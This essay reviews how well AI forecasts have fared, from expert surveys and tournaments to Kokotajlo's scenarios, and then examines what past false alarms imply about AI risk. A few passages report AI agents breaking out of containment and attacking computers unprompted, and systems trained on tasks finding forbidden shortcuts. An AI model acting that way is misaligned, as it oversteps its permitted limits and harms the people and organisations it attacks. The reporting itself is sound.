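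In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with Kaj Sotala. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, or from those that had already failed. These results seem to confirm the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, though Muehlhauser points out that about 70% of such predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the predicted dates were also still in the future in 2012, and a 2006 prediction that it would take twenty years seemed less plausible then than in 2026.

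### Forecasts that others could score

In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey, noted that milestones due within a decade would show how reliable the experts were. Language models were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, a few years ahead of that forecast.

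Forecasters also did fairly well in a contest that the website Metaculus held in 2018 and 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), they made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI and had an average Brier score of 0.146. Someone who always gave the actual outcome a 62% chance would score about the same. Many of the questions were still open when the organisers calculated this average.

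Five later projects supply most of the forecasts that people have scored since:

- In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores one or more years ahead. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments that score probabilities on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.
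- In December 2024 a survey by AI Impacts, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach various milestones.
- From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research group, published an analysis of the results.
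- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has collected forecasts since 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of the LEAP panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd is a writer on AI and a member of the panel. His scores are in the table with the others. MATH tests mathematics at school-competition level, and FrontierMath tests it at research level. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing software, OSWorld tests operating a computer, and Cybench tests breaking into programs. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert's solution.

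| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022 | 50.3% | Too little |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% chance of AI reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 | It did, in July 2025 | Too little |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the same | It did, in July 2025 | Too little |
| 2024 | AI researchers | A major unsolved mathematics problem by about 2054 | September 2026 | Too little |
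| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 1.1 on RE-Bench by end of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too much |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 60% on OSWorld by end of 2025 | 72.6% | Too little |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | 82% | Too little |
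| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | $16 billion revenue at three AI companies by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too little |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest's readers | 2% of Americans call technology the top national problem | About 0.6% | Too much |
| 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | AI assists 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too little |
| 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | AI handles three-hour tasks by end of 2026 | April 2026 | Too little |
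| 2025 | Superforecasters | $90 billion revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Passed by September 2026 | Too little |
| 2025 | Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too little |
| 2025 | Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too little |

In twelve of the sixteen rows, the forecasters underestimated what happened. The revenue figures are annualized, meaning the latest month's sales are multiplied by twelve. The "three-hour tasks" are ones that take a skilled person three hours and that AI completes 80% of the time.

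One of Todd's outcomes needs correcting. He puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. In October, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion widely reported in September, because the larger figure had counted sales through partners in full. With OpenAI at about $50 billion and Anthropic at around $65 billion, Todd's figure for September, the total was still about $115 billion, well above the superforecasters' $90 billion. Anthropic also counts sales through partners in full, but correcting for that would have to remove more than $25 billion to bring the total below their forecast. The OpenAI correction moves the outcome closer to the superforecasters' forecast and further from Todd's own, which was a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

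### Why most of them expected too little

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a low score to rise by the same few points each year will soon underestimate it.

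AI Digest's readers did better, probably because they were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also had some luck with timing, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. Without the later answers, the survey would have done much worse on that test.

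Revenue grew more than even these readers expected. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI number that was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion and that many readers expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

In the 2022 tournament, experts on average gave a 24.6% chance to the results AI later achieved on four mathematics and language tests, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Better language models produced all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

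The same is true of most of the table. Anyone who was simply very optimistic about language models in 2021 would have beaten nearly every forecaster in it, much as cheaper chips helped Kahn and Wiener. But Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress on one of their other questions, about making image recognition harder to fool.

The tournament's forecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

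All these forecasts had short horizons, mostly one to three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, concludes that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration. It adds that popular AI tests often become too easy within two years. So a forecaster can build a record on next year's scores, but not yet on whether AI will transform the economy by 2040. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no correlation with people's views of the long-term risks, so it doesn't help in choosing between those views.

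### Mathematics, decades early

The AI researchers made the largest error in the table. In December 2024 their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, thirty years away. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, less than two years later, in September 2026. The forecast was wrong even with Mullins's 30% margin, which allows nine years in either direction.

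On October 6, OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds more problems, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

Answers to these surveys change a lot with the wording and the year, so the researchers' date was probably not a carefully calculated forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 round, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the round a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Answers this far apart suggest that many respondents were guessing, and their guesses about mathematics shared an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

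People who gave probabilities did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The median for 2027 was 10%, and Todd's own estimate was 7%. This result alone does not show that the panel was badly calibrated, but the experts did worse on it than anyone who had given a higher chance.

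The median prediction of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. The rules require the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof can exist for some time before it counts.

Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by Jessica Taylor, correctly marks this as false. McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, while the researchers' median was about 28 years too late, but a score that records only hits and misses treats them alike. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also predicted that AI would soon do mathematics at this level. By Todd's account, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

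### Kokotajlo's essay on 2026

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT launched, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote down his best guess for the next year, assumed it had happened, and went on to the year after. He never expected every part of the resulting scenario to come true. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

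| Year in the essay | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers training runs that cost over $100 million | It did |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips | The fight began in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage worsened, and the factories were late |
| 2024 | AI propaganda increases enormously | It increased much less |
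| 2025 | Developers let models work longer instead of making them bigger | Broadly right |
| 2025 | Agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy | Agents came, but learned from mathematics, coding and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive | They did |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | More than a billion do |
| 2026 | Political groups use separate versions of the internet | They do not |
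| 2026 | AI has no visible effect on economic growth | Right so far |

Collier, an editor who finds the essay's accuracy frightening, says that few people in 2021 were predicting so much revenue. Kokotajlo says he kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can learn to hold a conversation, and then to write notes to itself while it works through a problem. After that, several copies can divide up a job. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

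Kokotajlo's mistakes are harder to group. Collier suggested that Kokotajlo had underestimated how long things take in the physical world, and the chip factories fit that explanation. Kokotajlo rejects it as a general rule because he also predicted no self-driving cars and too few chatbot users. He wrongly expected assistants to play video games with people because he hadn't worked out the cost of processing the images, which is high and would earn the companies little.

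The author and a sympathetic interviewer graded these predictions nearly five years later, without a scoring rule fixed in advance. A stricter judge might give less credit for "assistants arrive", because the phrase covers many possible products. Even so, the predictions laid out a specific sequence of developments, and most of it happened in roughly the predicted order.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

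Kokotajlo and his colleagues put many more numbers into *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the scenario's. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at more data.

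AI 2027 was much more accurate on some measures than others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

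The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse measure. Their choice of the lower overall figure suggests that they were not trying to flatter themselves. For the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, progress ran at 104% of the pace implied by their model and 66% of the pace shown on the graph they first published, which contained an error. They published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so others can regrade them.

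A slower pace delays the scenario's ending by less than readers might expect. The scenario began in spring 2025 and had AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 1.7 to 2.7 years later. At 65% of the pace, that transition would happen 2.7 to 4.2 years after the start, between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and that the rest of the scenario is correct.

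*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In February the same measure had been behind, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

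METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the group would not be surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The size of the speed-up matters more to the scenario than most test scores do, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. Other forecasters had considered large speed-ups unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that the next few years would bring six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. That would triple the pace of progress, which is more than METR's central estimate.

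### The loud claims

The public mostly hears a different kind of forecast, in which a famous person says that something dramatic will happen very soon. These have usually failed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve public predictions about 2025, of which one was correct, one was partly correct and ten failed. Nine of the ten failures were overestimates, including a forecast that one AI product would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The correct one was Marcus's sceptical prediction that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks he had set with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

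Most of the recorded forecasts therefore underestimated AI, while most of the attention-grabbing ones overestimated it. Taylor points out a selection effect that is probably the main reason. People who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect the most, while tournaments recruit people with a record of caution. The subjects also differ. Tournament questions are often about test scores, while the attention-grabbing claims are often about replacing human workers, which also requires employers to change how they work. Todd suggests that anything AI company leaders promised within six months was likely to take six to eighteen months. He applied that rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new claims.

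AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a hit rate of 20%, or one out of five settled claims, but the score looks different when compared with the original statements.

| The ledger's label | Original statement | Ledger's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning would do better within five years, though it might take ten | Missed |
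| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Elon Musk, 2024: this would "probably" happen the next year | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, March 2025: in three to six months | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, January 2025: we "may" see the first ones | Missed |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16% chance | Hit |

Altman's statement would not count as a forecast under Mullins's lexicon, because he said only that it "may" happen. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal, while his opponent, Paul Christiano, gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher estimate, but 16% is not a hit by the standard the ledger applies to the others. Leaving out both statements gives no hits out of three.

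Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made the best-known of these claims at a conference in Toronto. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", which was clearly wrong. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. Hinton did not say that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, though that was the obvious conclusion. He later told The New York Times that he had meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, so even a program that did it better would not have made radiologists unnecessary.

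### Forecasts of harm

Most of the forecasts in the first table are about what AI can do. Whether it harms people also depends on who uses it, what they want and how well others defend themselves, so a forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge how much harm it will cause.

Propaganda is the clearest example. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that political groups would use AI for persuasion and censorship on a huge scale, driving liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026. In his interview with Collier, he agreed that he was "probably just wrong about this overall". The technology can do some of what he feared. In experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in 2025, conversations with chatbots measurably changed voters' opinions of candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. But the experiments used volunteers, so they do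 not show that campaigns can reach millions of people this way.

Collier and Kokotajlo considered several reasons why the flood of propaganda did not come: technology companies became less willing to take sides in politics, people seldom change their core political beliefs, and it is hard to build a strongly partisan chatbot that doesn't embarrass its makers. Kokotajlo also allowed that the effect might be larger than it looks, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The hidden part of his forecast therefore can't be scored, but the visible part, in which the internet splits along political lines, did not happen.

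Newspapers have long predicted mass unemployment from automation. In a famous 2013 study, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They meant that machines might become able to do those jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. Many reports presented this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

By October 2026 AI had not had large effects on overall employment, and most forecasters had expected this, according to Todd. It may have had smaller ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. The fall began in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting staff, so economists disagree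 about the cause. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The period he gave does not end until 2030.

Warnings about cyberattacks have done better. AI Digest's readers gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium in 2025, and it did. They gave a 65% chance to a similar rise for models acting autonomously, which also happened. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which happened too. That forecast was too low because they had underestimated how much a model could help somebody with little training. Together, the three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. The readers also gave a 40% chance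 to a rise in the rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

These ratings measure how dangerous a model could be, not how much harm it has done. Brundage warned that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as likely false because there is no strong sign that it was true. But Brundage predicted the capability, which could exist without anyone having used it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The AI carried out most of the operation, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

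A year later the evidence was stronger. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. Some agents have also attacked computers without anyone telling them to. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists twenty years ago said they would start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites. He counts this scenario among the "wild prophecies" that have now come true, and complains that many sceptics are now waiting for some other event before they worry.

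Forecasters who expected AI to make hacking easier were right, though the attacks have mostly been faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones. The British centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the damage will depend partly on how many organisations follow that practice.

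## What past false alarms say about the next alarm

Many forecasts of famine, computer failure and the end of the world have come to nothing, and some people conclude that warnings about AI will too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who bet against Martin Rees on bioterror, made a careful version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), using the year 2000 bug as one of his examples. He adds that false alarms can be dangerous. In his account, fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles set off the arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. People also have limited money and attention, so spending them on imaginary disasters leaves less for real ones.

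Past false alarms count most against new alarms that rest on theory alone. Ehrlich could explain why harvests would fall short, and Drexler's arithmetic for self-copying machines was correct. If false alarms often come with a persuasive theory, then having one does little to distinguish the next alarm from them. And if the people raising it can't name anything that should happen before the disaster, nobody can check their theory in time.

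### What the coffee example can support

The blogger Scott Alexander has criticised a much weaker version of this argument that relies on one example: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He considered several readings of it, looking for one that makes sense.

One argument is that the false alarm about coffee proves alarms can be wrong. This refutes anyone who is certain that AI will be a disaster, but few people are. A single false alarm doesn't show that the next alarm is likely to be false, and Alexander points out that a lottery winner's story is no reason to expect to win.

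Another is that the example reminds people of similar cases. Somebody who hears about coffee may recall the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that alarms are usually false. But a different speaker could mention tobacco, leaded petrol or the painkiller OxyContin, which harmed many people before enough others took the danger seriously. Choosing between the two lists would require knowing whether people more often worry too much or too little. Alexander suspects that nobody has worked this out and that it may be impossible.

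The example could also be one data point towards a base rate, in which case its value depends on how the speaker found it. A speaker who went looking for a false alarm was bound to find one, so the listener learns almost nothing from it. The listener would learn something from a case drawn at random from a full list of alarms, though not much if they already knew of many others.

### Fifty alarms and no catastrophe

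The French mathematician Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has seldom or never happened:

chance for the next case = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

After fifty alarms and no catastrophe, the chance that the next alarm comes true is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. Adding the alarm about coffee to the list lowers the chance to 1 in 53.

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Without them, the estimate would be zero after any number of false alarms, even one. But the assumption gives the first alarm a 50% chance of being right, which is far too high for the end of the world. Replacing the 1 and 2 with ½ and 1, another common choice, lowers the estimate after fifty false alarms to 1 in 102.

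Fifty false alarms don't rule out a fairly high rate of true ones. If each alarm had a 5% chance of coming true, all fifty would still fail about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

The choice of reference class matters even more. Suppose the fifty alarms are 30 religious dates, 14 panics about technology and six warnings from people working in the relevant field. The first two groups are hypothetical, but the six warnings are real. They concern ozone loss, global warming, two-digit years in software, engineered bacteria, the collapse of the internet in 1996 and the Paddocks' famine of 1975. The first three identified a real danger, though people averted much of the harm from ozone loss and two-digit years.

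| Reference class | Alarms | Ended civilisation | Chance for the next | Danger was real | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty | 50 | 0 | 1.9% | 6 | 13% |
| Religious dates | 30 | 0 | 3.1% | 0 | 3.1% |
| Technology panics | 14 | 0 | 6.3% | 3 | 25% |
| Experts' warnings | 6 | 0 | 12.5% | 3 | 50% |

The estimated chance that the next alarm is followed by the end of civilisation is 3.1% for religious dates and 12.5% for experts' warnings, although this has never happened with either group. The experts' figure is higher only because there are fewer of their warnings, so the starting assumption of 50% has more influence. The estimated chance that the danger is real is also higher for experts' warnings, with better reason, since some of the experts were right about the danger. Even so, six handpicked warnings are far too few to establish a rate.

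Religious dates are a poor reference class for AI, because nothing connected the numbers in Daniel with events in 1844. Counting each date separately also overstates the number of independent failures. Camping's dates in May and October 2011 came from the same theory, so they are closer to one failure than two. If the 30 dates came from ten separate theories, the estimated chance that the next alarm is right would be 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 32.

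Experts' warnings are a closer match, since many of the people worried about AI build it. Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. But "the danger was real" is a much weaker claim than extinction, so readers can't apply the 50% from that column to the risk of human extinction.

### What specific evidence does to the estimate

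A base rate is only a starting point. Bayes' rule shows how much to change it when evidence about the particular case comes in:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the alarm is true than if it is false. A chance of 1 in 52 is the same as odds of 1 to 51.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance |
|---|---|---|
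| 1/10 | 0.1 to 51 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 to 51 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3 to 51 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 10 to 51 | 16% |
| 100 | 100 to 51 | 66% |

The 1985 Antarctic measurements had a high likelihood ratio for the ozone warning, because losing more than a third of the ozone would have been very surprising if chlorine were harmless. India's growing harvests had a ratio well below 1 for Ehrlich's prediction of famine. A forecaster's sincerity has a ratio close to 1, because people who raise false alarms are usually sincere too.

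People disagree about the ratios for AI. Some people predicted for decades that AI agents would break out of containment and hack other computers, and agents have now done so. Someone who thinks this was three times as likely if the larger warnings are true should move from 1.9% to 5.6%. A sceptic can reply that any system trained to finish tasks will sometimes find forbidden shortcuts, whether or not it could threaten humanity, which makes the ratio close to 1. Counting incidents won't settle this. Ten independent incidents with a ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 59,049, but if they all come from the same training methods, the later ones add little.

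### When a small chance justifies a precaution

In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Rabi's point implies that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of the disaster, times the share of the risk it removes, times the loss. If the chance is 1 in 52 and the precaution halves it, the precaution is worth taking when the loss would be more than 104 times the precaution's cost. So someone can believe an alarm is 98% likely to be false and still be right to act on it.

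Critics usually reply that this reasoning would justify far too many precautions. If responding to each of fifty alarms took 2% of the world's income, responding to all of them would use up all of it. The problem is worse for extinction, because some philosophers count the loss of all future generations, which is so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any expense.

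Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the benefit. One mistake is to ignore background risk, the other dangers that remain. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises the average to five, a gain of one century rather than millions of years. The other mistakes are to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, and to neglect how populations change.

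There is still a case for precaution despite Thorstad's objection, because protecting the people alive today is reason enough. A 1 in 52 chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people means about 16 million deaths on average. But the objection makes the expected loss small enough that the downsides of a precaution matter too. The biologists who paused some of their experiments before Asilomar lost only a little time, so even a small chance of an epidemic justified the delay. The Paddocks wanted America to let people in India starve, which would have done certain harm to prevent something that might never have happened.

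### Would anyone be left to record a true alarm?

Every list of past warnings of human extinction consists entirely of false ones, however dangerous the world is, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow" in their paper of the same name. They argue that people who estimate the risk of asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from the past will systematically underestimate the risk of any event that would have left no observers.

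An earlier paper by Ćirković, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), gives a toy model. Imagine 1,000 planets, of which 100 suffer a huge impact. On 90 of those 100, intelligent life never appears. Observers then exist on 910 planets, and only ten of these have had an impact. The true rate is 10%, but observers who compared notes would find 1.1%. The model's "overconfidence parameter" is the true rate divided by the apparent one:

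overconfidence = (1 − PQ) ÷ (1 − Q)

If P, the chance of an impact, is 0.1 and Q, the chance that an impact prevents observers from existing, is 0.9, the overconfidence is 9.1. As Q approaches 1, the overconfidence grows without limit, so the past would offer no reassurance about a catastrophe that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that estimates of risk are biased because only survivors can look back on past alarms. Suppose there were 1,000 safe worlds, where alarms never come true, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each alarm has a 5% chance of killing everyone. After fifty alarms, there would still be people in all of the safe worlds and about 77 of the dangerous ones. Someone who knew only that they lived in one of these 1,077 worlds should be about 93% confident that it was a safe one, so survival is evidence of safety. Similarly, a prisoner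 who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The objection is convincing, though it requires treating one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), put an upper limit on the risk without relying on humanity's survival. They reasoned that if cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they calculated that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about natural dangers but not about new technology, which has no such history.

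Even Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, who accepts the shadow, thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. (He worries more that humans could set off a natural disaster that is overdue.)

The selection effect also applies to few of the popular false alarms. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, or if power grids had failed in 2000, billions would have survived to record it. Those forecasts therefore still count as failures.

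### Experts who said it could not be done

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the story to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible.

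Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky give similar examples. Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible but built the first reactor three years later. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903.

Some of these examples are weaker than they first appear. Rutherford was discussing the methods of his day, such as firing protons at atoms, and he was right that they were a very poor way of producing energy. Szilard had only an idea the next day, and the first reactor ran nine years later. Fermi gave a probability of ten per cent, which is not a denial, since one in ten such events should happen. Wright was speaking after a disappointing season of glider tests.

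A more general reply is that a handful of cases from the history of technological prediction can't show how often experts make this mistake. Defenders answer that small samples can be very informative, as when someone with no idea what a sweet weighs puts one on a scale. That works for a sweet picked at random, but Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples because the experts were wrong. People don't collect cases where experts were right to call something impossible, such as perpetual motion.

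Alexander liked Russell's example when he first heard it, but he admits that it has the same form as the argument about coffee. The coffee argument shows that some alarms are false, and Russell's example shows that some denials are false too.

There is better evidence that experts' forecasts can be decades too late. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a major mathematical problem was about 28 years too late. The researchers were surveyed as a group, not picked for being wrong, although this was the worst of their errors scored so far. An expert's forecast that something is thirty years away is therefore a weak reason to ignore an alarm, but it doesn't follow that whatever experts doubt is about to happen.

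### What Karnofsky and Luu conclude about AI

Karnofsky and Luu graded futurists to learn whether to believe long-range forecasts about AI. Karnofsky, who published his essay on futurists in June 2022, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history.

He argues that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did tolerably well with almost no effort. Recent forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, involve far more work. They draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours to produce, written by people who have practised stating probabilities. He therefore thinks people should give these forecasts much more weight than the novelists' guesses. Even if they turn out no better than Heinlein's, he thinks they are good enough to take the possibility of transformative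 AI seriously.

Karnofsky's argument is weakest in assuming that more effort produces better forecasts. One reader replied that surveys and long reports may aim to look respectable rather than to be accurate, and guessed that think tanks do somewhat worse than the novelists. The statistical studies offer little support for Karnofsky's assumption. The forecasts Mullins checked, which came mostly from official documents, scored worse than Asimov's, though the scoring rules differed.

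In a September 2022 essay, Luu reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the AI forecasts use the same basic method as the failed futurists, with probabilities added. His main example is a model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computing transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and when that much computing will be affordable. Karnofsky summarised its results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

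Luu objects that the result depends heavily on how much cheaper computing becomes. The model gives a 34% chance by 2100 with no further improvement, and 88% with unlimited free computing. He thinks someone without deep knowledge of computer chips made up the figure in between. He would trust a plain guess of 80% more, because it would at least be presented as a guess.

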